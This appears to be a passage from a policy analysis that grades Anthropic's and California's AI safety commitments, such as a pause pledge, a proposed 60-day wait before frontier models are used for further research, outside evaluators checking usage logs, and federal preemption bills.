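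The pause pledge would have benefited most from a requirement for outside consent before it could be dropped. Anthropic dropped it before any rival had forced it to, so an outside body with a veto could have kept the pledge in place without stopping any training runs. The European Commission might have filled that role, since the AI Act lets it accept a developer's promise and make it binding. The pledge could still have failed later, in a close race, because a veto doesn't reduce what a company gains by going ahead.

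These marks may be too harsh. The pledge had some force in May 2025, when Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards in place at real expense. If documents from the current investigations showed that the pledge also held back a model that managers wanted to release, it would deserve at least a "partial" for consent, because something inside the company would have been acting as a veto. Any developer's purely voluntary pledge would deserve the same mark if the developer kept it for several months while a close rival took its customers.

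The most useful change to California's duty would also be to require outside consent before a company weakens its framework. Higher fines would not solve the problem, because a company that finds a commitment too expensive can rewrite the framework instead of breaking it. But companies would promise less at the start if they could not easily weaken their commitments later, so legislators might also have to set minimum commitments.

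Congress could remove the duty. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a bill in June that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Amodei opposes broad federal limits on the states. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) quotes him as wanting a federal law to be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", with liability for harm left intact.

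Anthropic's own draft bill had given a different impression six weeks earlier. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than a rival bill by Obernolte and Trahan, and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. Anthropic then said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A company that sincerely wants regulation may still prefer a mild version, so no promise in the table is rated "strong" for interests.

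The mark of "partial" for the visibility of California's frameworks may be too high. Amodei admitted in September that even when Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Researchers could check the other marks by grading the frameworks again on the 65 criteria that Stelling and her colleagues used in 2025. Higher scores would suggest that the law has made companies promise more and that the marks are too low, while vaguer texts would mean the marks are too high. A successful lawsuit over a breach that had harmed nobody would be good evidence that the penalties matter more than the table indicates.

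Under the proposed 60-day wait, a developer that finished training a model on 1 March could not use it to improve later models until 30 April. Amodei's wording would still let the developer sell the model in the meantime, so it would lose much less by keeping this promise than a promise to pause. But the wait applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could try to avoid it by improving its models in many small steps.

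Giving evaluators control over access to the new model would improve this promise most. The company's research teams could not use the model until the evaluators had signed, and the evaluators could check the permissions and usage logs. Their job would be easier than METR's was with automated research, because they would check who used a model and when rather than estimate how dangerous it was. They would still have to distinguish capabilities research from safety research, which often uses the same tools.

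Even a wait that every company observed might not gain much time. By Lifland's median estimate, a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Those figures generously assume that the wait covers every small improvement. Anthropic's 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout. Its six-week training delay would postpone it by only two or three days, probably because research continues in the meantime. These estimates are all very uncertain.

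Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait almost too short to discuss. He assumes there will be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and a decisive level of ability, which he considers optimistic. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, and six of 90 days total about a year and a half. He would prefer to stop altogether. He objects to how little Anthropic has promised, and would do so even if everyone were sure the company would keep its word.

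Anthropic's 14-day wait, which the company calls an experiment, will provide the first evidence on whether the marks for the proposed law are right. Embedded evaluators are already working there. After the company's next frontier model finishes training, they could report whether anyone used the model for capabilities research in the first two weeks, and how they knew. If they cannot tell from the logs, the "strong" mark for outside bodies is wrong, and a longer wait would be no easier to verify.
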